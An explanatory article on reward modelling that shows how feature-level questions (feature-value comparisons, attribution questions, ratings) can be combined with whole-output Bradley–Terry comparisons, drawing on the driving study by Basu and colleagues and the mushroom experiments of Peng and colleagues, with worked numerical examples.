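# Training reward models on feature-level comparisons as well as whole-output comparisons

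## What a choice between two outputs leaves out

A reward model is a learned function that scores outputs, such as a chatbot's answer, an image or a robot arm's path. The scores are meant to match a person's preferences. Developers use reward models where nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. They collect people's judgements, fit the reward model to them, and then train a second system, which produces the outputs, to earn high scores. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes this as the standard way of aligning language models with human preferences, and roboticists use much the same method.

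The judgement is usually a whole-output comparison, in which a person looks at two complete outputs and picks the better one. Most people can do this quickly, even when they could not produce a good output themselves or give one a numerical score. The choice records which output the person preferred but not why. Several research groups have therefore added questions about features, which are individual describable properties of an output, such as its colour, price or distance to an obstacle. They then train one reward model on both kinds of answer.

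### From choices to scores

The usual link between scores and choices is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(A)$ for the reward of output A and $r(B)$ for the reward of output B. The Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If two outputs have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being picked. An output whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, rising to 88% for a lead of 2 and 98% for a lead of 4. People sometimes pick the output they like less, and under the formula this becomes less likely as the gap in reward widens.

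Training runs the formula in reverse. The developer has the choices and wants the rewards, so an optimiser adjusts the reward model until the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes an error of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

The error is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen output 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower. The average error over all comparisons is the cross-entropy loss, the usual penalty for predicting yes-or-no events. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls the procedure logistic regression on reward differences.

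The model is a deliberate simplification. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its assumptions, which real data often violate: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference between two rewards matters, and each comparison is independent of the others and of who is answering.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, and Zhao proves that in a language model the added constant can vary from prompt to prompt. Scores are also comparable only where the data connect them. In the classical setting, with a fixed list of items, a chain of comparisons has to lead from any item to any other. *ResponseRank* (2025) extends this requirement to reward models that generalise from features, whose scores support meaningful comparisons only between items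 or features that similar training comparisons link.

### One choice, many explanations

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, illustrate the problem with a person foraging for mushrooms. In a simplified version, mushrooms differ only in colour (green or red) and weight (light or heavy), and the forager's reward is some number of points for being green plus some number for being light. The forager sees a green light mushroom and a red heavy one and picks the green light one.

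The two mushrooms differ on both features, so the reward gap between them is the colour points plus the lightness points. Any two point values with the same sum explain the choice equally well. The table lists four pairs that sum to 2. For each pair, it shows the choice the forager made and one the forager has not yet faced, between a green heavy mushroom and a red light one.

| Points for green | Points for light | Chance of picking green light over red heavy | Chance of picking green heavy over red light |
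|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 3 | −1 | 88% | 98% |

All four foragers look identical in the data. The first cares only about colour, the second only about weight, and the last likes heavy mushrooms but likes green ones more. On the new pair, their choices differ almost completely.

More comparisons don't always help separate the effects of two features. If every green mushroom in a wood is light and every red one is heavy, a thousand choices give a very precise estimate of the combined effect of colour and weight but no evidence of how much each contributes. Only pairs that break this pattern provide that evidence, such as a green heavy mushroom against a red light one, or two light mushrooms of different colours. If 20 pairs in 1,000 are like that, a reward model can get all of them wrong and still score 98% on the whole set.

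Comparisons between text outputs leave out the same information. Zhao gives the example of two answers to a medical question, one cautious and the other shorter but missing a critical caveat. A rater who prefers the cautious answer doesn't tell us how much caution mattered, or how much brevity would have mattered if both answers had been safe.

Experiments with simulated robots suggest that the danger is real and that ordinary testing can miss it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three tasks on 52,326 comparisons each, labelled using a known true reward. On comparisons held back from training, the reward models picked the right trajectory 93% to 98% of the time. The researchers then trained robots to maximise the learned rewards. A robot arm meant to reach for a target succeeded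 in 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for an arm trained on the true reward. An arm meant to scratch an itch succeeded in about 1%, compared with 97%.

A third task, feeding a patient with a spoon, shows how this happens. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the distance from spoon to mouth, which mattered, was correlated with the signed difference in position, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. The reward model learned to use the signed difference, so the highest-scoring behaviour was to move the spoon towards the patient's head and then behind it. Held-out comparisons could not reveal the error because they came from the same trajectories and had the same correlation.

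Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, deliberately made size and colour perfectly correlated in their training data. A simulated robot arm had to pick up the larger of two cubes, and the larger cube was red in all 1,000 training comparisons. A Bradley–Terry reward model reached 98% accuracy on new pairs of the same kind, but only 54%, close to chance, when the colours were swapped so that the larger cube was blue. A version that worked from camera images fell to 17%, which means that it usually scored the wrong cube higher. On a pushing task, however, with the cubes' sizes and colours supplied as numbers, the model kept 99% accuracy after the swap. A correlation in the data can therefore lead a reward model to learn the wrong feature, but it does not always do so.

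Adding more data of the same kind helped little. Hwang and colleagues trained one reward model on two tasks at once and raised the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000. Accuracy on the colour-swapped picking task rose from 57% to 69%. With the same increase, the better of two methods that also used a stated reason, such as "the cube is larger", rose from 73% to 91%. A program supplied the labels and reasons, so the reasons were always correct, which people's would not be. Even so, the comparison suggests that accuracy was limited more by missing information about which feature mattered than by the number of choices.

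### Four kinds of question about features

Researchers have tried to supply that information with questions that sound alike and yield different things.

| Kind of question | Example | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature-value comparison**: a choice between two values of one feature | "Do you prefer the colour of mushroom A or the colour of mushroom B?" | The order of values within that feature |
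| **Per-dimension comparison**: a judgement of which of two whole outputs is better on one named dimension | "Which of these two pictures is more beautiful?" | The relative quality of the two outputs on that dimension |
| **Feature attribution question**: which feature was most responsible for a choice between two outputs | "Was it mainly the colour or the weight that decided your choice?" | The importance of a feature to that choice |
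| **Feature rating**: a number for one output on one feature, with no second output to compare | "How clear is this answer, from 1 to 5?" | A level |

Feature-value and per-dimension comparisons are the easiest to confuse, since both take the form "A or B?". They differ in what the developer already knows. When Peng and colleagues ask "Do you prefer the size of mushroom A or mushroom B?", they already know the two sizes and want to learn which one the person prefers. When a rater says which of two pictures is more beautiful, everyone assumes that more beauty is better, and the developer wants to learn which picture has more of it. The rater is measuring a quality, so two raters could agree about which picture has more detail even if one likes detail and the other finds it fussy.

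Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, asked people choosing between two simulated drives which feature explained their choice. The answer to such a feature attribution question is specific to the pair being compared. In their model, the feature a person is most likely to name is the one with the largest product of its importance to that person and the difference between the two outputs on it. A passenger who cares above all about keeping clear of other cars will not name that feature when both drives keep the same distance. A feature with an importance of 5 and a difference of 0.1 has a product of 0.5, so it is less likely to be named than one with an importance of 1 and a difference of 2, whose product is 2. Attribution answers can also convey more information than choices. A choice between two outputs conveys at most one bit, as Hwang and colleagues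 point out, whereas naming one of seven features can convey up to 2.8 bits.

A rater can score a feature of one output without comparing it to a second, which is convenient for long texts. But a clarity score of 4 out of 5 doesn't show whether the rater would give up any accuracy to get to 5.

### When a reward is a sum of parts

Questions about a single feature make sense only if the answer does not hang on everything else about the output. The usual way to secure this is to assume an additive reward, a weighted sum of separate contributions, one from each feature. Peng and colleagues write it as

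$$R(a) = \sum_{j} \theta_j \, R_j(a_j),$$

where $a_j$ is the value of feature $j$ in output $a$ (green, for instance), $R_j$ scores that value, and the weight $\theta_j$ sets how much the feature counts overall. The mushroom table rested on a sum of this kind.

Decision analysts, who help organisations choose between options with several conflicting aims, worked out decades ago when such a sum is legitimate. Their condition is preferential independence. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, defines it for a pair of attributes, the field's word for features: the trade-offs a person makes between the two must not depend on the levels of the remaining ones. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, state the general result, citing Gérard Debreu's work of 1960 and the 1976 textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. With three or more attributes,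 an additive function can represent a person's preferences if and only if every subset of the attributes is preferentially independent of the rest. (Two attributes alone need a further condition.)

A cook might also care about a third feature, smell. When both mushrooms smell pleasant, the cook might put colour before weight and choose a green heavy one over a red light one, but when both stink, put weight first and reverse the choice. This breaks the condition, because in any additive reward the smell contributes equally to both mushrooms and cancels, so the preference cannot flip. Peng and colleagues mention a more radical failure, in which someone prefers a football to a basketball but has no separate preferences about bounciness, colour or size. That person's answers to questions about features would be noise.

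Smith and Dyer's condition guarantees that an additive function exists, but asking about one feature at a time may not find it. They present this problem as an argument between the two of them, using the example of a person who values a life as its quality, multiplied by the square root of its length in years, multiplied by a term for consumption. These preferences satisfy preferential independence, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If asked which quality of life lies halfway between 0.2 and 1, the person would naturally answer 0.6, but the correct additive function puts the midpoint at 0.447, the square root of 0.2 times 1. An analyst who adds up curves based on the natural answers gets a function that can rank whole lives in the wrong order.

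The problem arises because "halfway" refers to strength of preference, which involves assumptions that order does not. It affects the four kinds of feature question to different degrees. Ratings have the problem directly because each one is a position on a scale. Feature-value answers depend on order, so anyone who prefers a quality of 0.6 to one of 0.2 gives the same answer under either curve. But they can have the same problem if the loss converts how often people prefer one value into a score gap, as a Bradley–Terry loss does.

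### Local answers and trade-offs

An additive reward has two sets of unknowns. For $n$ attributes, Keeney counts $n$ functions of a single attribute and $n$ scaling constants that weight the attributes against each other. In *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012, first presented in 2005), Darius Braziunas and Craig Boutilier similarly divide the questions one can ask into local queries, which concern one attribute or a few, and global queries, which concern full outcomes. They favour local queries wherever possible because, as they explain in a companion paper, *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012), people can meaningfully compare outcomes on no more than five or six attributes.

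Local queries, however, don't show how strong each preference is. If the forager is asked for its preferred colour and weight and answers green and light, both numbers in the mushroom table must be positive. This rules out a forager who likes heavy mushrooms, which no number of choices between green light and red heavy mushrooms could have done. But 1.5 points for green and 0.5 for light fits every answer so far, and so does 0.5 for green and 1.5 for light. The first gives a 73% chance of picking the green heavy mushroom over the red light one, and the second gives a 27% chance.

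Asking more questions about colour alone does not reveal how much colour matters relative to weight. If all the colour scores were multiplied by ten, or by a tenth, every answer about colour would stay the same, but the ranking of whole mushrooms could change. The consistency of a person's answers would reveal the relative importance of each feature if people wavered less about features that matter more to the whole, but there is little reason to expect that they do. Someone can be quite certain that they prefer green to red and still hardly care about colour when choosing between whole mushrooms.

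Braziunas and Boutilier call queries about full outcomes "unavoidable" for putting the attributes on a common scale, but they need only a few. They fix a reference outcome, such as the worst one. For each attribute, they find out how much the person values the outcome with that attribute at its best level and everything else at the reference level. With $n$ attributes, this takes $n$ global questions, or $2n$ if the reference is not the worst outcome. Local questions can provide the remaining information.

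In reward modelling, whole-output comparisons serve as these global queries, which is a reason to keep them in the training data alongside the feature questions. Feature-value comparisons, per-dimension comparisons and ratings each stay within one feature or dimension, so they don't show how much one feature matters relative to another. Attribution questions are a partial exception because they set features against each other. If a forager who prefers green to red and light to heavy says that colour decided the choice between a green light mushroom and a red heavy one, the forager has implied that green is worth more than light. A whole-output comparison shows how the forager trades one feature for another only if each option is better on a different feature. The green light mushroom is better on both, so even a thousand choices between it and the red heavy one, combined with separate answers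 about colour and weight, would not show whether the forager prefers green heavy or red light.

All of this assumes that the features do not interact. Where they do, Braziunas and Boutilier use a looser form, generalised additive independence, in which each term of the sum covers a small group of features and the groups can overlap. One term might score colour and smell together, and another smell and weight. Because both terms depend on smell, points can be moved between them without changing any total. For example, the first term might give a green mushroom 10 points if it smells pleasant and 5 if it stinks. If we move 5 points from the first term to the second for every pleasant mushroom, and 5 points from the second to the first for every stinking one, the first term now gives the green mushroom 5 points if it smells pleasant and 10 if it stinks. The score of a single term therefore means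 nothing by itself. To get a meaningful local answer, the questioner has to hold the interacting features at stated values, for example by asking whether someone prefers green or red in a mushroom with a particular smell.

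## Asking drivers which feature decided their choice

The driving study by Basu and colleagues was an early test of feature attribution questions. In it, the reward model had to learn how a passenger wants a simulated car to behave.

A car that copies a passenger's own driving may drive in a way the passenger does not want. *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* (Basu, 2019) describes an experiment in which people drove a simulator and later judged their own style, a more defensive one and a more aggressive one, without knowing which was theirs. They tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own, and mistakenly believed that they were picking their own. Comparisons avoid this problem, but each one yields little information, so the researchers also asked people which feature decided their choice.

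### How the answers change the weights

The reward is additive, and each feature contributes its measured value times a weight:

$$R(\text{drive}) = \sum_{f} \theta_f \, \Phi_f(\text{drive}).$$

Here $\Phi_f$ is the value of feature $f$ accumulated over the whole drive, and $\theta_f$ is the feature's weight, which is the only unknown. The seven features are closeness to the centre of the lane, closeness to the edge of the road, alignment with the road, distance to other cars, speed, a preference for the right-hand lane and a penalty for reversing.

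Basu and colleagues do not fit a single set of weights. They keep a belief $b(\theta)$, which gives every candidate set of weights a probability, and revise it after each answer $a$ to a query $q$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta, q).$$

The update raises the probability of candidates that made the answer likely and lowers the probability of the others, so it needs a model of how a passenger with given weights would answer.

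For the comparison, they use the Bradley–Terry model with one extra number, the rationality coefficient $\beta^c$:

$$P(\text{A preferred} \mid \theta, q) = \sigma\big(\beta^c\,(R(A) - R(B))\big).$$

At $\beta^c = 0$ the passenger is tossing a coin, and as $\beta^c$ grows the passenger makes fewer mistakes. For the attribution question, the probability of naming feature $f$ is

$$P(f \mid \theta, q) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta^f\, \theta_f\, |\Phi_f(A) - \Phi_f(B)|\big)}{\sum_i \exp\big(\beta^f\, \theta_i\, |\Phi_i(A) - \Phi_i(B)|\big)},$$

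where $\beta^f$ is a separate rationality coefficient for this kind of question. The probability of the two answers together is the product of the two formulas.

Asking which feature decided the choice can help distinguish between sets of weights that predict the same choice. Suppose drive A beats drive B by one unit on both clearance from other cars and speed, and two candidate sets of weights are equally likely. The first gives clearance a weight of 1.5 and speed 0.5, and the second reverses them. With both rationality coefficients at 1, the passenger has an 88% chance of choosing A under either set, so the choice leaves the probabilities at 50–50. If the passenger then names clearance, the probabilities move to 73–27, because that answer has a 73% chance under the first set and 27% under the second. The same two answers about another such pair of drives would move them to 88–12.

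The negative logarithm of the product is a sum of two errors, one per question. The joint loss that Peng and colleagues built in 2024 for feature-value comparisons has the same form.

### What the product assumes

Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that, given the weights, the feature a passenger names is independent of the drive they choose. Basu and colleagues chose this assumption so that a passenger who picks the wrong drive by mistake can still supply useful information about the features. They also mention an alternative in which the feature answer depends on the choice, and a passenger is likely to name only features that favour the chosen drive.

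The two versions can lead to different interpretations of the same answers. Suppose drive A keeps further from other cars, drive B is faster, and the passenger picks A and names speed. Under the product, naming speed is evidence for a high weight on speed, even though the passenger has just turned down the faster drive. Under the alternative, speed can explain the choice of A only if the passenger dislikes speed, so the two answers together are evidence for a negative weight. The alternative is closer to what people usually mean when they give a reason for a choice, but a mistake in the comparison would also distort the interpretation of the feature answer.

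The formula for naming a feature has a more basic problem with dislikes. It takes the absolute value of the difference between the drives but keeps the sign of the weight, so a strongly disliked feature looks unimportant. For example, suppose a passenger hates being near the edge of the road (a weight of −3), hardly cares about speed (0.1), and is choosing between drives that differ by one unit on each. With $\beta^f = 1$, the formula gives the passenger a 4% chance of naming the road edge. If it used the absolute value of the weight too, the chance would be 95%.

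This may be only a slip in notation. Basu and colleagues write that people name the feature that best accounts for the difference in reward, which fits the absolute value, and their formula for estimating $\beta^f$ from real answers includes it. Basu's dissertation repeats both formulas unchanged. The difference would matter for their road-edge feature, which increases as the car approaches the edge, because a passenger who wants to keep away from the edge needs a negative weight. If the software did use the signed version, the simulations could not have revealed the error, because the simulated passengers answered according to the same formula as the learner. Real passengers would not have answered that way, so the error would have put the feature questions at a disadvantage in the user study.

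People may not be able to report accurately what decided their choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of chatbot answers and then justify each choice. On four trials per person, Wu secretly swapped the answers, so the justification page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the answer they had rejected. If passengers also make up their reasons afterward, the feature they name is weaker evidence about the weights than the model assumes. The comparison with driving is loose, though, because Wu's participants wrote free-form reasons while seeing only one answer, whereas the passengers picked from seven features and their choices weren't swapped.

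### Choosing the next pair

A learner can need fewer questions if it chooses them itself. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues taught a simulated car this way in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), choosing each pair of drives to maximise the "volume removed" from the space of candidate rewards. Basu and colleagues extended the method to the two-part question.

The volume is the probability that an answer takes away before the belief is rescaled to sum to 1. For an answer $a$, it is

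$$V(q, a) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[1 - P(a \mid \theta, q)\big],$$

the average, over the current belief, of how unlikely each candidate made the answer. The learner doesn't know which answer it will get, so it averages $V$ over the possible answers and picks the pair with the highest expected value. If half the belief predicts A with certainty and the other half predicts B, either answer removes half the volume.

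Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in this measure. If the two drives in a question are identical, every candidate gives each answer a 50% chance. Either answer then removes half the volume, the highest possible score for a two-way question, but the learner finds out nothing because the candidates' relative probabilities stay the same. The two-part question has the same flaw. With two drives and seven features there are 14 possible answers, each with a probability of 1/14 when the drives are identical, so the expected volume removed is 13/14, again the maximum.

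Bıyık and colleagues instead recommend information gain, which Basu and colleagues had mentioned as an option. Information gain is the learner's uncertainty about the person's answer minus the uncertainty the person would have when giving it. If the two drives are identical, both uncertainties are one bit, so the gain is zero. If the candidates split evenly between the two answers and the person is certain, the gain is one bit.

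The flaw probably did less damage in the driving study than it could have. Basu and colleagues chose from a fixed pool of 7,000 pairs of drives, built from 19 plausible reward functions and 40 traffic situations, and every drive was the best one under some reward function. Some pairs could still be nearly identical, because the best manoeuvre could be much the same under two reward functions.

### Simulated passengers

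The first tests used simulated passengers with known weights. Using 20 true reward functions and up to 40 queries, Basu and colleagues tested learning from comparisons alone against learning from comparisons plus attribution questions. They measured the probability that the final belief gave to the true weights, the probability it gave to all weights close to them, the alignment between the true weights and the most probable candidate, and regret, which is the true reward the car loses by driving according to the learned weights.

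When passengers never made mistakes, the feature questions improved all four measures. The statistical evidence was strongest for the probability of the true weights (F = 374, p < 0.0001) and weakest for the alignment of the best candidate (F = 4.89, p = 0.02). The extra answers therefore did more to concentrate the belief on the true weights than to improve the best candidate.

To simulate realistic mistakes, the researchers ran a pilot study with a few people. The researchers estimated each person's weights, asked about new pairs, and found the rationality coefficients that made the answers most likely. They estimated a coefficient of 3.8 for attribution questions but used a more cautious 2.5 in the simulations. They repeated the experiment 100 times for each of the 20 reward functions, and the feature questions again improved all four measures.

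It is unclear how accurately these simulated passengers made comparisons. In the pilot, people compared more accurately when they also answered feature questions, and according to the text, the simulation followed the pilot. But one figure caption, read with the definitions in the text, gives a coefficient of 5 to passengers who only compared and 2 to those who also named features, which would make the second group less accurate. If the labels are right, the method with feature questions did better despite noisier comparisons, but if they were swapped, part of its gain came from having more accurate passengers.

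A third experiment avoids this uncertainty because all its comparisons were perfect. The learner assumed a coefficient of 2.5 for the feature answers, while the simulated passengers' actual coefficient ranged from 0.01 (almost random) to 30 (almost perfect). Performance varied between the level reached with comparisons alone and the level reached with error-free feature answers. Even when the learner treated nearly random answers as fairly reliable, it did little worse than with no feature answers.

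That is milder than one might expect from *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022), which found that overestimating people's rationality can do serious harm. If someone mistakenly picks a drive that is worse by one point, a learner that assumes a coefficient of 1 gives this mistake a 27% chance under the true weights. A learner that assumes 5 gives it 0.7%, so a single mistake nearly rules the true weights out. Underestimating rationality makes the learner slower to settle on weights but does less harm, which is why Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side, as Basu and colleagues did with 2.5. In the driving simulation, the perfect comparisons probably also limited the harm, since they kept correcting the learner's belief about the weights.

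### Passengers who say "I don't know"

Naming a feature is harder than picking a drive, and sometimes no feature stands out, so Basu and colleagues let the simulated passengers skip the feature question. A passenger skipped it when the probability of naming each of the seven features was within 0.066 of 1/7, or between about 8% and 21%. The learner then used only the comparison between drives.

They tried this in two ways. In one, passengers could skip, but the learner chose pairs as if they would always answer. In the other, the learner predicted when a passenger would skip and accounted for this when calculating the expected volume removed. The table gives the results after 40 queries.

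| | Probability of the true weights | Probability of all weights close to the true ones |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers must always answer | 0.012 | 0.6 |
| Passengers may skip, learner does not predict it | 0.016 | 0.8 (0.9 elsewhere in the text) |
| Passengers may skip, learner predicts it | 0.003 | 0.23 |

Skipping helped, presumably because it removed answers that were little better than guesses. But predicting the skips lowered performance to about the level of comparisons alone. This surprised the researchers, who expected a better model of the user to help. They suspect that the volume measure works badly with this model of skipping.

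The flaw that Bıyık and colleagues found doesn't explain the result alone. A pair that everyone would skip leaves only the two comparison answers, so its expected volume removed can't exceed one half, while the maximum for a pair that people would answer is 13/14. Predicting skips should therefore have made the learner less likely to choose nearly identical drives. The results are also averages over 100 runs with a single true reward function, and may not hold for other reward functions.

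An opt-out can help even when the learner uses it as evidence. Bıyık and colleagues gave people an "About Equal" option in whole-output comparisons, and simulated users made fewer wrong choices with it. Their learner treated "About Equal" as evidence that the two rewards were close. A skip in the driving study implied that no feature dominated, but the learner left its belief about the weights unchanged.

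### Ten people and their cars

Basu and colleagues recruited 10 undergraduate and graduate students with at least a year's driving experience for the user study. Each answered 20 queries of each type and could skip feature questions. From these answers, the researchers learned two reward functions per person, one from comparisons alone and one from comparisons with feature answers. They then computed the best drive under each reward function in 10 new traffic situations and asked the participants to choose between the two drives and rate both.

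Participants chose the drive from the feature-question method 74% of the time. They also rated it higher for matching what they wanted, matching what they expected, being a car they would ride in, and combining safety with efficiency. All four differences were statistically significant. This is better evidence than accuracy on held-out comparisons would have been, because people judged the behaviour that each reward function produced. The comparison doesn't show how close either car came to their ideal. Ten students are also a small sample, however many drives each judged.

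The feature method collected more answers than the comparison-only method from the same number of queries. Twenty comparisons can convey at most 20 bits, while 20 comparisons with a choice among seven features can convey up to 76. The study didn't test whether a developer with a fixed amount of people's time would learn more by asking feature questions or by asking for more comparisons. Participants rated the usefulness of the feature questions 5.8 out of 7 on average, and agreed that they would answer them to help the car learn, even if it took extra effort.

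Basu and colleagues also point out that the method needs features that people can understand, such as "distance to other cars". The internal features of a neural network often don't meet this requirement.

### Better answers or easier pairs?

The pilot study unexpectedly found that people compared drives more accurately when they also answered feature questions. Their average rationality coefficient for comparisons was 5.65, compared with 1.6 when people only compared drives. For two drives whose rewards differ by 0.5, this means choosing the better one 94% of the time instead of 69%. Feature questions might make people more accurate by getting them to look at what differs between the drives.

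As another explanation, the researchers suggest that the method with feature questions may have chosen pairs that were easier to compare. Each method selected its own pairs, and this one favoured pairs with small overall differences, confined to a few features, because those made the feature answers more useful.

The coefficient doesn't fully allow for this, because the gap in reward it multiplies is the only kind of difficulty in the model. The model predicts the same accuracy for two drives whose rewards differ by 0.5 because of speed alone as for two that differ on all seven features and end up 0.5 apart after the pluses and minuses cancel. Most people would find the first pair much easier, and their better answers would raise the coefficient whether or not they were asked a feature question.

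Bıyık and colleagues provide some evidence that the choice of pairs matters by itself. They gave the same people 15 comparisons chosen by volume removed and 15 chosen by information gain, with no feature questions in either set. Participants found the information-gain pairs easier to answer on two simulated tasks and a real robot. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those pairs.

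Participants in the driving pilot believed that the feature questions had improved their comparisons, rating that statement 6.0 out of 7 on average. But they could not check their own accuracy, and they had seen different pairs under the two methods.

The difference in accuracy is large enough to account for much of the gain in the user study. Suppose half of the remaining candidates score one drive 0.5 higher and the other half score the other drive 0.5 higher. A comparison then conveys about 0.11 bits with a coefficient of 1.6 and 0.69 bits with one of 5.65, so a learner could progress several times faster even if it ignored every feature answer. The 74% therefore reflects the feature answers, the different pairs and any extra care in comparing, in unknown proportions. The best evidence that the feature answers themselves help comes from the simulations with perfect comparisons, where neither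 method could gain from more accurate choices. However, those simulations show this only for simulated passengers who name features as the model predicts.

Someone who adopts the whole method may not mind where the gain comes from, since the easier pairs are part of it. It matters more to someone who wants to add feature questions to pairs that are already fixed. To settle whether the feature question improves the comparison, researchers could have two groups compare the same pairs and ask only one group the question. In a later study of 12 people, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) separated two related influences and found that better-chosen pairs and naming an uncertain feature before the comparison each improved the learned reward.

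## One loss for feature-value and whole-output comparisons

The passengers in the driving study named the feature that decided a choice, which is evidence about how much each feature matters. Peng and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2024) ask feature-value questions instead. They show a person two mushrooms, ask which is better, and then ask about each feature in turn. With six features, each pair yields seven answers instead of one.

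The setting is a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which someone picks one of several options and receives its reward immediately. The choice doesn't affect later ones, so there is no need to work out which moment earned the reward, as there would be with a long robot movement. A mushroom is also worth the same whatever the other options are.

### From two kinds of answer to one loss

The method needs the additive reward, $R(a) = \sum_j \theta_j R_j(a_j)$, in which $R_j$ scores the value of feature $j$ and the weight $\theta_j$ sets how much that feature counts. For the choice between whole mushrooms, Peng and colleagues use the ordinary Bradley–Terry error. If the person chose $a$ over $b$, the whole-output loss adds up

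$$L_{\text{whole}} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(R(a) - R(b)\big).$$

For the feature questions they apply the same formula to single features. Write $p_j$ for the value of feature $j$ that the person prefers and $q_j$ for the other value. The preferred value may belong to the mushroom that the person rejected. The feature loss is

$$L_{\text{feat}} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(R_j(p_j) - R_j(q_j)\big).$$

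Additivity matters here because the reward model has to produce a score for "green" without knowing anything else about the mushroom. The joint loss is a weighted sum of the two, with a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses:

$$L = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{whole}} + \beta\,L_{\text{feat}}.$$

Peng and colleagues derive the feature loss by analogy with the whole-output loss, but it also follows from a statistical argument. Suppose that each of the $n+1$ answers about a pair is a separate Bradley–Terry choice, with errors that are independent across answers. The probability of all the answers is then the product of their individual probabilities, and its negative logarithm is $L_{\text{whole}} + L_{\text{feat}}$. At $\beta = 0.5$ the joint loss is half of this sum, so minimising it gives the scores that make the person's answers most probable. Any other $\beta$ gives some answers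 more weight than others. At $\beta = 0.2$, for example, one whole-output answer counts as much as four feature answers.

$\beta$ multiplies the error outside the logistic function, as if the person had given the same answer several times. The rationality coefficients in the driving study instead multiply the reward gap inside the function.

The independence assumption is optimistic, because someone who has just picked mushroom A may favour A's colour and size to stay consistent. The seven answers would then contain less information than seven independent answers.

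### A predictor for each feature

Peng and colleagues use linear networks, which omit the usual nonlinear functions between layers. Each feature has its own predictor, which turns the feature's value into a score and shares no parameters with the other predictors. A final layer multiplies each score by its weight $\theta_j$ and adds the results.

The way feature values are encoded limits what a linear predictor can learn. If price is a single numeric input, the predictor can only multiply it by a weight. Preferring a $200 fare to a $300 one then pushes the predictor toward scoring lower prices higher across the whole range, and it can't represent someone who likes a medium value best. If each value has its own input, the predictor learns a separate score for each, so an answer comparing green with red doesn't change the score for brown. The simulated mushrooms have three values per feature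 but only one true weight per feature, which suggests that the values were encoded as numbers.

Two stacked linear layers can't compute anything that a single one couldn't. Doubling a feature's scores and halving its weight leaves every prediction about whole mushrooms unchanged, so whole-output choices alone can't determine the scores and the weight separately. The feature loss can separate them because it depends on the scores but not on the weights. Peng and colleagues make this easier to see in an earlier workshop version of the paper, where they give the feature scores their own symbol, a lower-case $r$, and put only $r$ into the feature loss.

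The paper is less clear about how the layers learn. It describes the feature predictors as "trained independently without sharing parameters". Read strictly, this could mean that only the feature answers train the predictors and only the whole-output choices train the final layer. The two losses would then never conflict, and $\beta$ would affect only how fast each part learns. If the whole-output choices also train the predictors, as a single joint loss normally implies, $\beta$ determines which kind of answer has more influence when the two would move a score in opposite directions. The example below assumes this second reading.

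### A worked example

Mushroom A is green and light, and mushroom B is red and heavy. Partway through training, the reward model scores green at 0.5, red at 0, light at 0 and heavy at 0.2, with both weights $\theta_j$ fixed at 1. This gives A a reward of 0.5 and B 0.2. The person prefers green to red and heavy to light, and picks A for its colour despite its lightness.

The whole-output loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5 - 0.2) = 0.554$. The colour answer adds $-\log\sigma(0.5) = 0.474$ to the feature loss, and the heaviness answer adds $-\log\sigma(0.2) = 0.598$, for a total of 1.072. At $\beta = 0.5$, the joint loss is $0.5 \times 0.554 + 0.5 \times 1.072 = 0.813$.

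Training changes each score in the direction that lowers the loss. For an error of $-\log\sigma(d)$, the push on the gap $d$ is $1 - \sigma(d)$, which is the probability the model assigned to the answer the person did not give. The model assigned A a 57.4% chance of winning, so the whole-output choice pushes up the scores of A's two features by 0.426 each per unit of step size and pushes down the scores of B's two features by the same amount. The table shows these pushes next to those from the feature answers.

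| Score | Push from the whole-output choice | Push from the feature answers | Joint push at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | +0.426 | +0.378 | +0.402 |
| Red | −0.426 | −0.378 | −0.402 |
| Light | +0.426 | −0.450 | −0.012 |
| Heavy | −0.426 | +0.450 | +0.012 |

Training on the whole-output choice alone moves the score for "light" in the wrong direction. After one step of size 1, the model would score light at 0.426 and heavy at −0.226, although the person prefers heavy. With the joint loss, it would score light at −0.012 and heavy at 0.212, which is still the right order.

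The difference shows in a pair the person hasn't seen, a green heavy mushroom against a red light one. Before the step, the model gives the green heavy mushroom a 67% chance. The whole-output choice leaves this at exactly 67%, because it credits colour and lightness equally and the two changes cancel. The joint step correctly raises it to 82%, since this person prefers green to red and heavy to light.

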